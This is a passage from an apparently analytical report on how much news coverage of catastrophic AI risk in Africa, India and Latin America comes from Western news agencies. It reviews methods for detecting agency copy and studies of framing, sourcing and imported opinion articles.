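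A front-page Daily Telegraph story about broken sewer pipes at Wembley stadium carried a reporter's name. But most of its main facts and quotations were in the previous day's copy from the Press Association, Britain's national agency, and the rest had appeared in two other newspapers. The 49% figure includes copying from rival papers, so it is somewhat too high for agencies alone.

The gap found in Britain between credited and actual use of agency copy may not apply elsewhere. Boumans, Trilling and colleagues (2018), in *The Agency Makes the (Online) News World Go Round*, compared 247,161 Dutch news articles from 2014 with everything the national agency ANP sent out that year. They judged that 48% of the articles were mostly ANP copy. De Telegraaf, the largest popular paper, never credited the agency in print or online. The other titles credited it in 70% to 96% of the articles that used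 its text.

These rates allow a rough estimate of how much agency copy the African count could have missed. If African outlets credited AFP and Reuters as often as those other Dutch titles credited ANP, the two agencies' true share of the sample would be between 22% and 30%. It would exceed half only if outlets credited the agencies on fewer than 42% of the articles they took from them. That is possible, since De Telegraaf and the British papers fell well below that rate, but the number of articles that did name AFP suggests that many African outlets are more open about using agency copy than De Telegraaf is.

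Boumans and colleagues also found that the agency share averaged 68% on the Dutch news sites and 23% in the printed papers. The African study covered only websites, so people who read a printed paper in Accra or Nairobi may see a smaller share of agency copy than the study found.

A researcher's choice of archive can also hide agency copy. Boumans and colleagues cite an earlier American comparison in which LexisNexis, a database widely used to study newspapers, lacked at least half of the stories in major papers. Its licences let it hold only one copy of an agency story, however many papers had printed it. A count of AI warnings in such an archive would make newspapers' coverage look far more original than it is.

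### Matching sequences of words

Comparing the texts themselves avoids relying on credit lines. A common method is to list every run of five consecutive words in a local story and check whether each one appears in the agency's story. The containment score is the share that do. The three sentences below are invented to show the calculation.

| Version | Sentence | Runs shared with agency | Containment score |
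|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | A researcher resigned from Anthropic on Tuesday and accused the company of gambling with human lives. | | |
| Light edit | A researcher resigned from Anthropic on Wednesday and accused the company of gambling with human lives. | 7 of 12 | 58% |
| Desk rewrite | Accusing Anthropic of gambling with people's lives, one of its researchers quit the company on Tuesday. | 0 of 12 | 0% |

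Each sentence has 16 words, which make 12 overlapping runs of five (words 1 to 5, words 2 to 6, and so on). The light edit changes only the seventh word, which appears in five of the runs, so 7 of the 12 still match. In a full story of 600 words, one changed word would break 5 runs out of 596 and leave the score at 99%. The desk rewrite adds no new information, yet it scores zero.

The score divides the shared runs by the length of the local story because newspapers often cut agency copy. A newspaper that prints the first 300 words of a 600-word AFP story and adds nothing scores 100%. Some researchers instead divide the shared runs by the number of distinct runs across both stories. That would give the same newspaper about 50%, so they would need a low threshold to recognise its story as a copy.

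Chris Paterson, an American media researcher, used an early version of this method on the most popular American and British news sites. He counted the words that fell inside any copied run of five or more words. Paterson (2003), in *Prospects for a Democratic Information Society*, gives the example of a 642-word story about UN troops in the Congo that CNN published as its own. Runs copied from Reuters made up 553 words and runs copied from AP another 29, for a total of 91% of the story. Small edits lower Paterson's percentage less than they lower the containment score. The light edit in the table would score 94% by his method, because 15 of its 16 words are in copied runs. Percentages from studies that count differently are therefore not comparable.

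Paterson followed 15 large international stories in the first half of 2001. On web portals such as Yahoo and AOL, an average of 85% of the text matched agency copy, compared with 43% on sites that did some of their own reporting. He repeated the study in 2006 with ten stories. According to Newswatch's *Online international news a duopoly of Reuters-AP* (2006), he concluded that dependence on agencies had grown over the five years, from 68% to 85% on portals and from 34% to 50% on news sites. But he had earlier published higher figures for 2001, and compared with those, the portals had not changed and the news sites had risen by only 7 percentage points. The samples were also too small to show a trend, and Paterson called the 2006 figures tentative.

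His general finding, that most people reading international news online were reading copy from two agencies, is more secure. *International news on the internet* (Paterson, 2007) repeats it. The sites he studied belonged to some of the richest media companies in the world, which weakens the assumption that heavy use of agency copy is mainly a problem of poor newsrooms. Galtung and Ruge's Norwegian figures weakened the same assumption for the 1960s.

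Matching also produces false alarms, because unrelated stories can share copyright notices and stock phrases such as "did not respond to request for comment". Nicholls (2019) found this in *Detecting Textual Reuse in News Stories, At Scale*, which compared more than 160,000 American and British articles from one month of 2017 with the output of four agencies. He recommends ignoring any seven-word run that appears in 50 or more articles. He also recommends treating an article as original if less than 5% of its seven-word runs match another article's, or less than about 10% for five-word runs.

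Quotations are a more serious problem for AI warnings. Any story that quoted Coxon's posts at length would share long runs of words with AFP's story, even if the reporter had never seen it. Nicholls marked the text inside quotation marks so that he could count it separately, and a count of AI warnings would need to do the same. But setting quotations aside would occasionally miss copied text, such as PTI's paraphrase of Coxon, which The Pioneer put in quotation marks.

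Nicholls found that agencies supplied 27% of the text, and that outlets usually credited them when they used a lot of it. These findings look much more reassuring than Cardiff's, but much of the difference probably comes from how the two studies handled rewritten agency copy. The Cardiff researchers read the stories and could recognise an agency's facts in a reporter's own words, while Nicholls used a program that could only find identical runs of text. The results are also hard to compare because Nicholls measured words across all kinds of news, and the Cardiff researchers measured whole stories about Britain.

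### Rewrites and translations

Counting credit lines and matching words both miss agency copy that a local paper's desk has rewritten, because the credit line names the local paper and the sentences are new. Paterson found this at Sky News, whose international stories seemed to draw only on agencies, although Sky had extensively reworded them in its own concise style. Word matching would make Sky look more original than a site that printed Reuters stories in full and credited them to Reuters.

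With AI tools, this kind of rewriting takes almost no effort. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, tested how well a matching program could link altered news articles to their originals. They edited 200 articles as a client newspaper might, removing the agency's credit and the first line and cutting the last 30%. The program linked 92% of the edited copies. They then asked three language models to rewrite the same articles as a different newspaper would, keeping every fact, name and number. The program linked none of the 600 rewrites.

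Metales and colleagues also checked for people, places and organisations that appeared only in the later of two stories, since a rewrite rarely adds any. This separated AI rewrites from independent reports of the same event very well, but it recognised only 17% of the stories that journalists had derived from a shared source. The test can miss a rewrite if the newsroom adds one name from its own files, so it doesn't yet reliably detect rewrites by people.

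They also ran the matching program on 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019, and it linked 19% to a near-copy at another outlet. When they checked 150 of the matched pairs, 123 were real copies, but only 52 of those were agency stories. Most of the others were shared between papers with the same owner or syndicated from another publication. A match therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a story came from an agency. In India, for example, the Hindustan Times and Mint have the same parent company, so a match between them could mean that they share staff work.

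In Latin America and in papers published in Hindi, Swahili or Hausa, translation makes agency copy harder to detect than rewriting does. No five-word run in an English story will match its Portuguese version, except perhaps in a name. In *Rewrite the News*, Kuntur, Smirnova and colleagues (2026) dealt with this by using software that turns each sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning, so that sentences with similar meanings can have similar numbers even in different languages. They compared 1,037 English-language stories by Slovenia's national agency with 237,551 stories it had received from 15 foreign agencies in seven languages. They compared only stories from the same day, and discarded any match in which the foreign story had arrived after the Slovenian one.

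They report that 52% of the Slovenian agency's stories reused foreign material, but after the check on timing they count 387 stories with a valid match, or 37% of the total. The 52% may include matches they had discarded. The 387 stories contained 989 matching sentences, fewer than three each on average, so many of the stories may have been largely original. Reuse was least common in the opening sentences, so a researcher who read only the first paragraph of each story would miss much of it.

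The method may mistake independent reports of an AI warning for copies. When Kuntur and colleagues tested it on pairs of similar sentences that were not paraphrases of each other, it scored them about as highly as real paraphrases. If two reporters separately wrote that Coxon had left Anthropic on Tuesday, the program could take one sentence for a copy of the other. For news about a single, widely reported event, the method is better for finding possible copies for a person to check than for giving a final figure.

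### A count that would settle the question

The Latvian study *Pulling a rabbit out of a hat* is a useful model because it follows one subject. It compared online coverage of a 2021 local government reform with the output of LETA, the national news agency, and concluded that LETA had prompted 47% of the articles. It also includes interviews with editors about the reasons.

For a similar count of coverage of catastrophic AI risk, researchers would first choose a list of events, before looking at any coverage. It could include the three joint statements, Coxon's resignation and OpenAI's dismissals, along with minor events, such as test results, that fewer outlets reported. The researchers would also choose the outlets in advance. The African study covers neither India nor Latin America, so the outlets should include large and small newsrooms in countries such as India, Brazil, Mexico, Argentina,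 Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa, and papers in local languages. For each event, the researchers would collect every story those outlets printed or posted over two weeks, whatever the headline.

Researchers would also need the agencies' complete feeds, in every language and with every revision. A researcher who had only one version of AFP's Coxon story could mistake a line from another version for local reporting. Collecting agency stories from clients' websites would not be enough, because clients cut them. Full feeds are expensive, but Kuntur and colleagues got theirs by working with a national agency that already received them, and a large newspaper could help in the same way.

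Software could then pick out the direct copies and likely translations. Two people would read the rest and, without seeing each other's decisions, sort it into syndicated articles, desk rewrites and independent reporting. Shared mistakes would be some of their best evidence. A staff story that repeats AFP's "playing with our lives", or EFE's description of Coxon as an engineer, probably used that agency's text, even if someone reworded it heavily. The researchers could check how often such guesses are right by asking a sample of reporters what they had worked from.

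Researchers would need a random sample of about 385 stories to estimate a country's agency share to within 5 percentage points. They would probably need more, because stories from one outlet about one event tend to have the same origin. Small countries would not have enough stories. Nkoala and colleagues found only 11 articles from Malawi with AI in the headline in 19 months, so for a country like that researchers would have to include every story and accept a rough estimate.

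Researchers should count readers as well as stories. One AFP story on a popular site could reach more people than twenty staff articles on small ones, so most readers could be getting their warnings from AFP even if most stories were local. Researchers should also run this count on the same outlets' stories about AI and jobs, to check whether the foreign share is larger for stories about extinction.

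The dependency view would be right about where the coverage comes from if more than half of the stories in most of the countries were agency copy, syndicated articles or rewrites of either. A share close to the one-fifth found in the African sample would count against it. Stories that local reporters wrote directly from posts on X should be counted separately, since no agency supplied them.

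## Whether agency copy changes how catastrophic risk is framed

Newspapers in Delhi, Lagos and London buy from the same three agencies. If agency copy determined how these newspapers present catastrophic AI risk, their coverage should be similar. Several research teams have compared AI coverage across countries, and most found moderate differences. None of them separated agency copy from staff stories, so their results are only indirect evidence of the agencies' influence.

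### How often a warning appears, and how a paper tells it

Most of these studies counted how often a subject came up, which doesn't measure how it was framed. Suppose AFP sends out 20 stories about AI and extinction in a year, and three client papers each publish 200 stories about harms from AI. Those totals alone would not show whether the papers framed the risk as AFP did.

| Paper | Extinction stories printed | Share of its stories on AI harms | How it tells them |
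|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 9% | AFP's text, unchanged |
| B | 4 | 2% | AFP's text, unchanged |
| C | 18 | 9% | Staff stories about what the home government could do |

A and B frame extinction the same way whenever they cover it, and only C frames it differently. A researcher who counted subjects would instead find A and C identical and B very different. The percentages also depend on everything else a paper prints. If A added 200 stories about AI and jobs, its share would drop to 4.5% without any change to its extinction coverage.

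Comparing coverage between countries doesn't show whether the agencies determined how the warnings were framed. Where coverage differs, editors may have printed fewer warnings but left the wording of each one unchanged. Where it is similar, reporters may have read Coxon's posts for themselves, and people who start from the same posts often write similar stories.

### Existential risk in 27 countries

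In January 2025 Mowafak Allaham, Kimon Kieslich and Nicholas Diakopoulos published a count of the harms that news outlets in 27 countries had linked to AI. Existential risk appeared in 7.24% of the 16,312 articles that reported a harm. It ranked fifth of their six categories, behind societal, legal, content-safety and cognitive risks and ahead of environmental ones. The share was 9.0% in Europe, 6.7% in North America and lowest in Africa. The sample had no outlets from Latin America.

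Africa's low share is weak evidence against the idea that agencies determine what African outlets cover. If African editors printed a representative selection of what Reuters and AFP sell to Europeans, their share would be close to Europe's. But regional shares can differ for other reasons. Europe and North America also differ from each other, and nobody attributes that gap to American dependence on foreign agencies.

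National averages are also a poor way to detect the effect of agency copy, because most stories come from other sources. Nkoala and colleagues found that AFP and Reuters supplied about a fifth of AI articles in their African sample. Suppose that 9% of agency stories about AI harms mention extinction on both continents, while the figure for other stories is 9% in Europe but only 3% in Africa. Africa's overall share would then be 4.2% (0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 3), less than half of Europe's 9%, even though readers on both continents saw the same agency copy.

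Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos suggest that some pressures in the news business push outlets towards uniform coverage. Shared agency copy would be an obvious one, but they did not test for it.

### AI safety in India and South Africa

Later in 2025, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos compared news coverage in six countries, including India and South Africa, in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*. They used GDELT, a free database that monitors online news around the world, to find articles from January 2022 to October 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4o then listed the harms in each article and assigned each harm to one of seven categories. The final sample had 12,385 articles that reported at least one harm.

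The category closest to catastrophic risk is "AI system safety, failures and limitations". The first two columns of figures below are the researchers' own, and the last two follow from their counts. The final column shows articles in the safety category as a share of the total for all seven categories. An article can fall into several categories, so one with three kinds of harm counts three times in that total.

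| Country | Articles reporting a harm | Share with an AI safety harm | Harms listed per article | AI safety as a share of all categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1,255 | 14.8% | 2.6 | 11.0% |
| South Africa | 206 | 18.4% | 3.1 | 11.4% |
| Australia | 561 | 14.4% | 3.1 | 9.3% |
| Israel | 266 | 21.4% | 2.6 | 14.5% |
| United Kingdom | 2,114 | 18.9% | 3.1 | 11.8% |
| United States | 7,983 | 20.1% | 3.0 | 13.2% |

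Indian outlets covered AI safety less often than British ones (14.8% against 18.9%). Indian articles listed fewer harms of every kind, perhaps because they were shorter, and this probably explains much of the gap. As a share of all the categories covered, AI safety was nearly as prominent in India as in Britain. By that measure, the gap with the United States also narrows but doesn't close.

South Africa's figure is based on only 38 articles. The usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 13% to 24%, which includes every other country's figure in the table. That interval is too narrow if outlets shared copy, because the standard formula treats each article as independent. Two sites that print the same Reuters story add two articles to the sample but only one piece of reporting.

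The category fits catastrophic risk badly. It covers AI that pursues its own goals and AI with dangerous capabilities, but also AI that is merely unreliable or hard to understand, so a driverless car that fails in heavy rain would count. Terrorists using AI to make a biological weapon would instead fall under malicious use, a reckless race between developers under socioeconomic harm, and people handing key decisions to machines under human-computer interaction. Catastrophic risk is therefore spread over at least four of the seven categories, and the published figures don't break those down any further, so India's 14.8% could include a great many extinction stories or hardly any.

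Allaham and colleagues warn that outlets can cover a risk equally often and still describe it differently. In the safety category of their American data, left-leaning outlets wrote about weak systems, such as a ChatGPT whose "crude guardrails" users could easily break, while right-leaning outlets concentrated on mass harm and on AI "annihilat[ing] humankind". All of these outlets could have bought the same AP stories, so access to a common supplier doesn't make outlets frame a risk the same way. But the right-leaning group included sites such as Hot Air and RedState, which mostly publish commentary, and commentators have more freedom than a news desk running an agency story.

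The Indian and South African samples are too narrow for a similar comparison, because *The Times of India* and the broadcaster NDTV published 76% of the Indian articles, and the news site Daily Maverick published 72% of the South African ones. However, NDTV states under much of its agency copy that its staff changed only the headline. Anyone with NDTV's 371 articles could use those notes to sort them and compare how agency stories and NDTV's own described AI's dangers.

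### Caution in North American and Indian papers

*The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) came closer to measuring framing, because it examined what lesson each story taught. It covered 8,924 articles about AI published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 large English-language outlets. Three were Indian (*The Times of India*, *Hindustan Times* and *The Hindu*), four were North American, two were from China and Hong Kong, and three were from the Middle East. None were from Africa or Latin America.

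GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash each wrote a one-sentence moral for every article and reduced it to a few keywords. The keywords for North American stories tended to be words such as "skepticism", "risk", "exploitation" and "greed". Stories from the other regions more often had morals about progress, prosperity and cooperation. Piper and Pearman marked a story as cautionary if its keywords included any of 13 terms, among them risk, safety, privacy, fairness and trust. North American stories were 15.1 percentage points more likely to be marked cautionary.

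The researchers adjusted for whether each article was positive, neutral or negative, to find out whether the gap reflected a particular worry about AI or generally gloomy journalism. The gap fell to 5.0 points. It stayed between 3.9 and 6.3 when they left out each newspaper in turn, so no single newspaper was responsible for it.

The gap between India and North America also narrowed. Before the adjustment, the odds that an Indian story had a cautionary moral were about half those of a North American story. Afterwards they were about a fifth lower than the North American odds. The Middle Eastern outlets no longer differed detectably from the North American ones, so China and India accounted for nearly all of the remaining gap.

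Piper and Pearman conclude that a broad negativity in North American news explains most of the difference, but their adjustment doesn't quite establish that. The models were instructed to judge how each story represented AI, not how gloomy the story was overall. A story with the moral that AI is dangerous will nearly always represent AI negatively, so adjusting for negative representation also removes much of any difference in that moral.

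The 4,000 comparison articles, which mentioned AI only in passing or not at all, are better evidence. About 41% of the North American ones were negative, compared with 15% to 25% elsewhere. This supports the idea that the negative tone is a general style and not specific to AI coverage, but the support is weaker if the models judged these articles by the same instructions about AI.

Either way, the finding fits poorly with the stronger versions of the dependency view. If Western agencies had passed a cautionary frame on to their clients, the Indian papers should have resembled the North American ones more closely. Galtung's version, in which journalists outside the West learn to see events as Western journalists do, also predicts a gap smaller than the unadjusted difference.

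But "caution" here covers much more than catastrophe. A story about a bank leaking customers' data could be tagged "privacy" and count as much as one about human extinction. In the 27-country count, existential risk was less common in North America than in Europe, so a cautious press does not necessarily write much about extinction. Indian papers could be much more positive than American ones about AI in banking, farming and schools, and still print every extinction warning in AFP's words.

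Piper and Pearman have released the morals, keywords and other labels for the articles they studied. If a researcher could match these to credit lines, they could easily check whether agency stories in the three Indian papers were more cautionary than staff stories. That would test the agencies' influence far better than any comparison of national averages.

### Other comparisons

*Global news media coverage of artificial intelligence* (Ittefaq, Zain and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 countries, some rich and some poor. According to Piper and Pearman, it also found North American coverage more negative than coverage elsewhere. The study used automated methods such as topic modelling, in which software groups words that tend to appear together. These methods can identify a cluster of articles about risk but are poor at distinguishing articles that endorse a warning from those that mock it.

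*Mapping the sociotechnical imaginaries of generative AI* (Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared newspapers in Britain, the United States, China and India. The British and American newspapers were more dystopian, while the Chinese and Indian ones were more utopian and emphasised economic growth, social progress and technological leadership. The dystopian coverage was mostly about lost jobs and misinformation, so the study is weak evidence on extinction. Wang's earlier study with Downey and Yang, *AI anxiety?*, examined whether each country's politics, economy and culture influenced stories about AI in nine newspapers from Britain, China and India.

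A more useful result in *Mapping the sociotechnical imaginaries of generative AI* than the national rankings is that newspapers in all four countries drew on the same hopes and fears, but differed in how often they used each one. One would expect this if agencies and Western papers supplied the stories and local editors chose among them, but also if people in all four countries had seen the same films. The categories come from the British-based scholars Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, who paired four hopes about intelligent machines with four fears, including an uprising. Researchers who use these eight categories will tend to find a common set of stories anywhere, because they have to fit anything unusual into one of the categories or leave it out.

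There is very little evidence for Latin America. Researchers at Manchester and Groningen compared coverage in *The New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and Brazil's *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes the coverage as more nuanced and critical than people had assumed. It is hard to judge how Brazilian journalists frame AI from *Folha*, because it translates articles from *The New York Times*. Any resemblance between the two papers could partly come from the same articles appearing in both.

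Research in more languages suggests that extinction was a minor theme in the first years after ChatGPT's launch. *A computational mapping of global digital discourse on ChatGPT* used GDELT's records of 141,509 articles in more than 100 languages. The main themes were education, professional work, governance and social inclusion, and the tone was cautiously optimistic. However, the study tracked coverage of ChatGPT, so it may have missed articles about extinction that didn't mention ChatGPT.

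### What the databases add and remove

Researchers can detect the effect of agency copy only if their database includes that copy. GDELT and Factiva, the commercial archive that Piper and Pearman used, probably err in opposite directions.

Factiva, Dow Jones's news database, may lack much of the agency copy that newspapers printed, as may LexisNexis, because newspapers usually can't license out text that belongs to AFP or Reuters. If that copy was missing from the Indian papers in Factiva, the sample would consist mainly of articles by the papers' own staff, and Indian coverage would seem less like Western coverage than it was in print.

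That would make the comparison less useful for judging agency copy, but it would suggest that Indian reporters are more hopeful about AI than American ones when they write their own stories. Supporters of domestication theory would expect this, though Galtung would not have.

The GDELT sample went through three filters. Allaham and colleagues started with 921,057 links and kept only the 178,172 from news sites on a curated list, to exclude aggregators and press-release services. Aggregators carry a lot of agency copy, so this step probably removed some. It didn't remove all of it, because the American sample still had 194 articles from AOL, one of the portals on which Paterson found mostly agency text. The American sample also included Channel NewsAsia, which carries a good deal of agency copy but is based in Singapore.

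The researchers could then download only 31,252 of the articles, or 17.5%. Some of the others were behind a paywall or a sign-up page. Losing these probably raised the agency share of the sample, since papers that charge readers have more reason to write their own stories. Some articles from such papers remained, including 869 from *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* combined.

Other pages had disappeared, which probably lowered the agency share, because agency contracts often limit how long a client can keep a story online, while a paper can keep its own work up indefinitely. The researchers don't report how many articles they lost for each reason, so the net effect is unclear. In India, where two large free sites supplied most of the articles, the sample may well contain more agency copy than Factiva's does.

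If so, a gap in Factiva's archive is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because both studies found Indian coverage less concerned with danger than American coverage. Their findings agree only roughly, since one study counted safety problems and the other counted cautionary morals.

All of these samples are also old for this subject. The two main ones end in September and October 2024, so they cover both joint statements of 2023 but not the superintelligence statement of October 2025 or the warnings of September 2026. Many of the 2026 warnings were public posts on X, so staff reporters may have relied less on agency copy than in 2023. But the news came so fast that they may instead have relied on it more.

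The newest comparison covers 2025, when the monitoring company Carma analysed 12,000 articles from 500 outlets. Middle East AI News' *Global AI coverage is optimistic, but audiences more cautious* reports that 57% of coverage was positive, that European media were more cautious, and that Middle Eastern and North African media were more inclined to present AI as a chance for development. These figures measure tone towards AI in general, not how the articles treated extinction.

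### Comparing agency and staff stories on one event

A direct test would compare agency and staff-written stories about the same event in the same newspaper. Researchers would take a warning that many papers covered, such as Coxon's resignation, and find papers that ran both an agency story and one of their own within the same week. Comparing the two stories within each paper would remove differences in country, politics and audience, which comparing national averages would not. Papers that ran only one kind of story could provide a second, weaker comparison.

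Two people would read each story separately and record the same few things about it. They should not know who wrote it, so someone would first have to remove credit lines and phrases such as "told AFP".

| What the readers record | Possible answers | Why it matters here |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | AI could, may or will kill people | Translators and headline writers often change this |
| Scale | Everyone, many people, or an unspecified number | Without "everyone", the story may not be about extinction |
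| Cause | Careless companies, uncontrollable machines, rival states, criminals | Shows whom the reader is likely to blame |
| Remedy | A slowdown, national law, a treaty, none | Shows whether readers' own government has a part |
| Qualifications | Doubts about the estimate, the low risk from current models | A story can keep the warning and lose these |
| Home country | Any mention of its officials, companies or institutions | The plainest sign of local adaptation |

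The readers would have to score headlines separately from the text beneath them, because a single score for The New Indian Express' page would have hidden the difference between the paper's own headline and AFP's text.

The smaller the difference between agency and staff stories, the more stories researchers need to detect it. If 20% of agency stories and 40% of staff stories mentioned the home government, about 80 of each would usually be enough. If the figures were 20% and 25%, researchers would need about 1,100 of each, more than most countries could supply for a single event. They would need even more if many of the agency stories were copies of one text. A study of this kind would therefore probably miss a small effect of agency copy.

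Selection needs to be measured separately from framing. With the agencies' full feeds, researchers could work out what share of the available warnings each paper printed, then examine framing only in those it printed. A paper like B in the invented example would have printed a small share of the warnings, with framing identical to AFP's.

The main weakness of this design is that editors are more likely to assign a reporter to a story when they already see a local angle. Staff stories might therefore mention the home government more often even if agency copy had no influence. Staff stories also tend to appear later, when there is more to report.

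Slips in the agencies' own copy offer a way round this. For example, AFP's Portuguese version of Hubinger's statement left out the word "all". Researchers could check whether staff writers at AFP's Brazilian clients later repeated the weaker wording more often than writers at papers that used another supplier. If they did, AFP's wording would have influenced stories that AFP didn't write. The same method would work with the Spanish future tense in EFE's version, or with any other slip that reached some papers and not others.

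A large difference between agency and staff stories in the same papers would suggest that agency copy gives readers a frame that local reporters would not have chosen. If the two kinds looked alike, reporters may have copied the agencies, learned the same habits as agency journalists, or described the same event accurately. Researchers could narrow these explanations down by adding an event that local reporters covered first, such as a hearing in Brasília on whether people could lose control of AI. If the Brazilian stories still blamed the same companies and proposed the same remedies as AFP's stories from San Francisco, the reporters could not have got this framing by copying AFP's account of the hearing.

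## Who is quoted and whose opinion is printed

A reporter influences a story's frame by choosing whom to quote, since those people describe the danger and say what to do about it. When a newspaper runs agency copy, the agency has already made that choice. AFP's story on the resignation reached Indian newsrooms already quoting Coxon and Hubinger. An editor could have cut either of them in seconds, but adding an Indian computer scientist would have required reporting.

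Desk rewrites usually quote the same people as the stories they are based on. The second of the two stories The Pioneer's Delhi desk produced that day ends by saying that neither company had responded to requests for comment. Business Insider, which the story names as its source, had made those requests.

To add a local source, a reporter has to find a suitable expert, contact them and wait until they are free and have read Coxon's posts. The New Indian Express had AFP's story online by mid-morning, so a rival that held its story for an afternoon interview would have been hours late. It could have published AFP's text at once and added the interview later, under a credit such as "with agency inputs", which Indian papers often use. The source also has to be willing to discuss human extinction with a newspaper. Some academics would worry about looking foolish to their colleagues, and an official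 might need a minister's permission.

Newspapers can end up with only foreign sources even when they don't use an agency. The Argentine business daily El Cronista based *El padrino de la inteligencia artificial lanzó una peligrosa predicción* on what Geoffrey Hinton had said on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO*. Anyone can quote a podcast, and most readers would rather hear from a Nobel laureate like Hinton than from an Argentine lecturer. In Mexico, El Universal credited *Crecen advertencias sobre el riesgo de la IA* (2026) only to "Agencias". Its summary describes politicians in the United States demanding laws on AI but doesn't mention what Mexican politicians thought.

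Latin American newspapers also share stories through Grupo de Diarios América (GDA), an alliance of 12 papers that includes O Globo in Brazil, El Tiempo in Colombia and La Nación in Argentina. On 11 September 2026, GDA's site carried a story from Chile's El Mercurio, *Hay un "riesgo significativo de que la rápida aceleración de las capacidades…"*, about Paul Christiano, an American AI safety specialist who had just joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. Christiano wrote that AI's rapid progress could soon lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control.

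The network passed news from one Latin American country to others, which Galtung thought was rare among countries outside the West. But El Mercurio's sources were Christiano's post on X and OpenAI's website, so the statements being passed on were American. Christiano had called for national and international coordination, which was a good reason to ask someone in Santiago what Chile could do, but no Chilean appears in the main text.

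### The names in Brazilian AI news

*Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News* (Hernandes and Corsi, 2024) provides the most detailed evidence on who appears in Latin American coverage. Hernandes and Corsi collected 7,514 articles mentioning artificial intelligence from 13 popular Brazilian news outlets, published between July 2023 and February 2024, and kept the 3,560 in which it was a central subject. Software then grouped the articles by the words they shared and counted the names of people, companies and places.

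Fifteen of the 20 most frequent names belonged to technology companies, their products or their executives. ChatGPT came first with 2,922 mentions, followed by OpenAI and Google. The only two people on the list were Sam Altman, with 1,070 mentions, and Elon Musk, with 798. The only Brazilian institution was the Superior Electoral Court, with 494.

Hernandes and Corsi conclude that the coverage relies heavily on industry sources. That may be right, but a count of names is weak evidence for it. An article about a new phone can name Samsung ten times without quoting anyone who works there. The ranking would also miss local experts even if they were often quoted, because their mentions would be spread across many names. If 1,000 of the articles had each quoted a different Brazilian professor and named that professor three times, none of the professors would have come close to the 388 mentions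 of Intel, the least-mentioned name on the list.

The evidence on foreign material is more direct, though also limited. "The New York Times" was the most common four-word phrase, with 119 mentions. Some were in articles that Brazilian outlets had licensed from the paper, and others were in news about its lawsuit against OpenAI. BBC articles dominated a group of 524 about fake images and other misuse. But Hernandes and Corsi read only the ten most typical articles in each group, so they can't say what share of the 524 came from the BBC.

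None of the groups was about extinction. The largest, with 1,089 articles, covered AI at work, and most of the social concerns were about fake videos and elections. A second grouping method, which required at least 40 articles per topic, found 188 articles on regulation and international affairs, with "risks" and "security" among the typical words. Those could include stories about catastrophic risk, but such stories were too few or too scattered to form their own topic.

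Local institutions were prominent when they did something newsworthy. Two of the four busiest days for AI news were 27 and 28 February 2024, when Brazil's electoral court made rules for the use of AI in that year's elections. Brazilian desks could clearly report on AI from Brasília when there was an event to cover, but Brazilian officials had given them much less to report about extinction.

Some of this has changed since the sample ended. Brazil now has legislators and lawyers who spent months on the AI bill that the Senate passed, and in September 2026 warnings of human extinction were major news. But at least some of that coverage still came from abroad, including a BBC story in Correio Braziliense and a Bloomberg story in InfoMoney.

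### What reporters and specialists say

The Pulitzer Center, an American non-profit that funds journalism, asked reporters about the obstacles. Fermiano and Goerg, in *From Hype to Reality*, surveyed 90 journalists in 32 countries between June and September 2024 and interviewed 12 specialists in subjects such as digital rights, AI ethics and policy.

When asked what prevents in-depth reporting on AI in their region, 53% of the journalists chose a lack of training and 51% chose a poor understanding of basic concepts. Only 34% chose difficulty getting access to "data or sources", and some of them may have had trouble only with data, not with finding people to quote. On a separate question about what support reporters needed, 38% chose introductions to experts, far fewer than chose training or money. If these answers are typical, introductions would help, but many reporters would first need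 to learn enough about AI to know what to ask.

The regional samples are too small to rely on. Eleven of the journalists were from Africa and seven from South America, so the 46% of African journalists who followed technology companies' social media posts for information on AI were five people. The journalists also volunteered to take part, and half had already written about AI, so they probably knew more about the subject than most of their colleagues.

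Several of the specialists, by contrast, thought that reporters called the wrong people, or none at all. One said that a legal scholar with something to say about AI would reach only peers and students, because "the journalist is already in the company's conference." Most agreed that reporting from the ground usually meant reporting from Silicon Valley or another business centre. An interviewee who worked in Africa described being treated as "the enemy of progress" for criticising large technology companies there, which would make some experts reluctant to speak.

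A few of the specialists also listed a focus on existential risk among journalists' misconceptions about AI. They thought prominent people in the industry had encouraged this focus, and that it drew attention away from bias, privacy and work. One wanted the media to cover "existing harms, more than existential harms". The Pulitzer Center wanted the study to guide its existing AI Accountability Network, which supports critical reporting on AI. It chose interviewees who had worked on AI or other new technologies, and none of their profiles mentions catastrophic risk as a speciality. A reporter who used networks like these would hear from more local experts on AI, but many of them would call the extinction story a distraction.

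Their objection deserves space in the coverage, but it is mainly a judgement about priorities. A reporter who wants to know whether Hubinger's estimate is reasonable would also need to ask someone else.

### Opinion articles from abroad

Foreign opinion, like foreign news, is cheap and arrives ready to print, so newspapers have a reason to use it even though their opinion pages should depend less on foreign suppliers than their news pages do. A columnist in Delhi can argue about Coxon's warning without knowing anyone at Anthropic.

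Project Syndicate, based in Prague, sells commentaries by economists, former ministers and academics to newspapers worldwide, and charges those in poorer countries little or nothing. Editors can also reprint The Conversation's articles for free, or run columns from the American and British papers whose news they license. An article by a local academic may also cost very little, but an editor has to commission and perhaps rewrite it, and few readers will know the author's name.

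The best-known opinion articles warning of AI catastrophe have come from a few authors and American publications. In March 2023 the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in Time for shutting down large AI training runs everywhere. The same month the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari and two American co-authors warned in The New York Times about losing control of the technology. The suppliers also distribute the opposite view, such as a 2024 Project Syndicate article in which the economist Daron Acemoglu, who teaches in the United States, argued that the debate on AI safety focuses on the wrong danger. An editor who uses foreign opinion articles can therefore print either side without publishing a local author.

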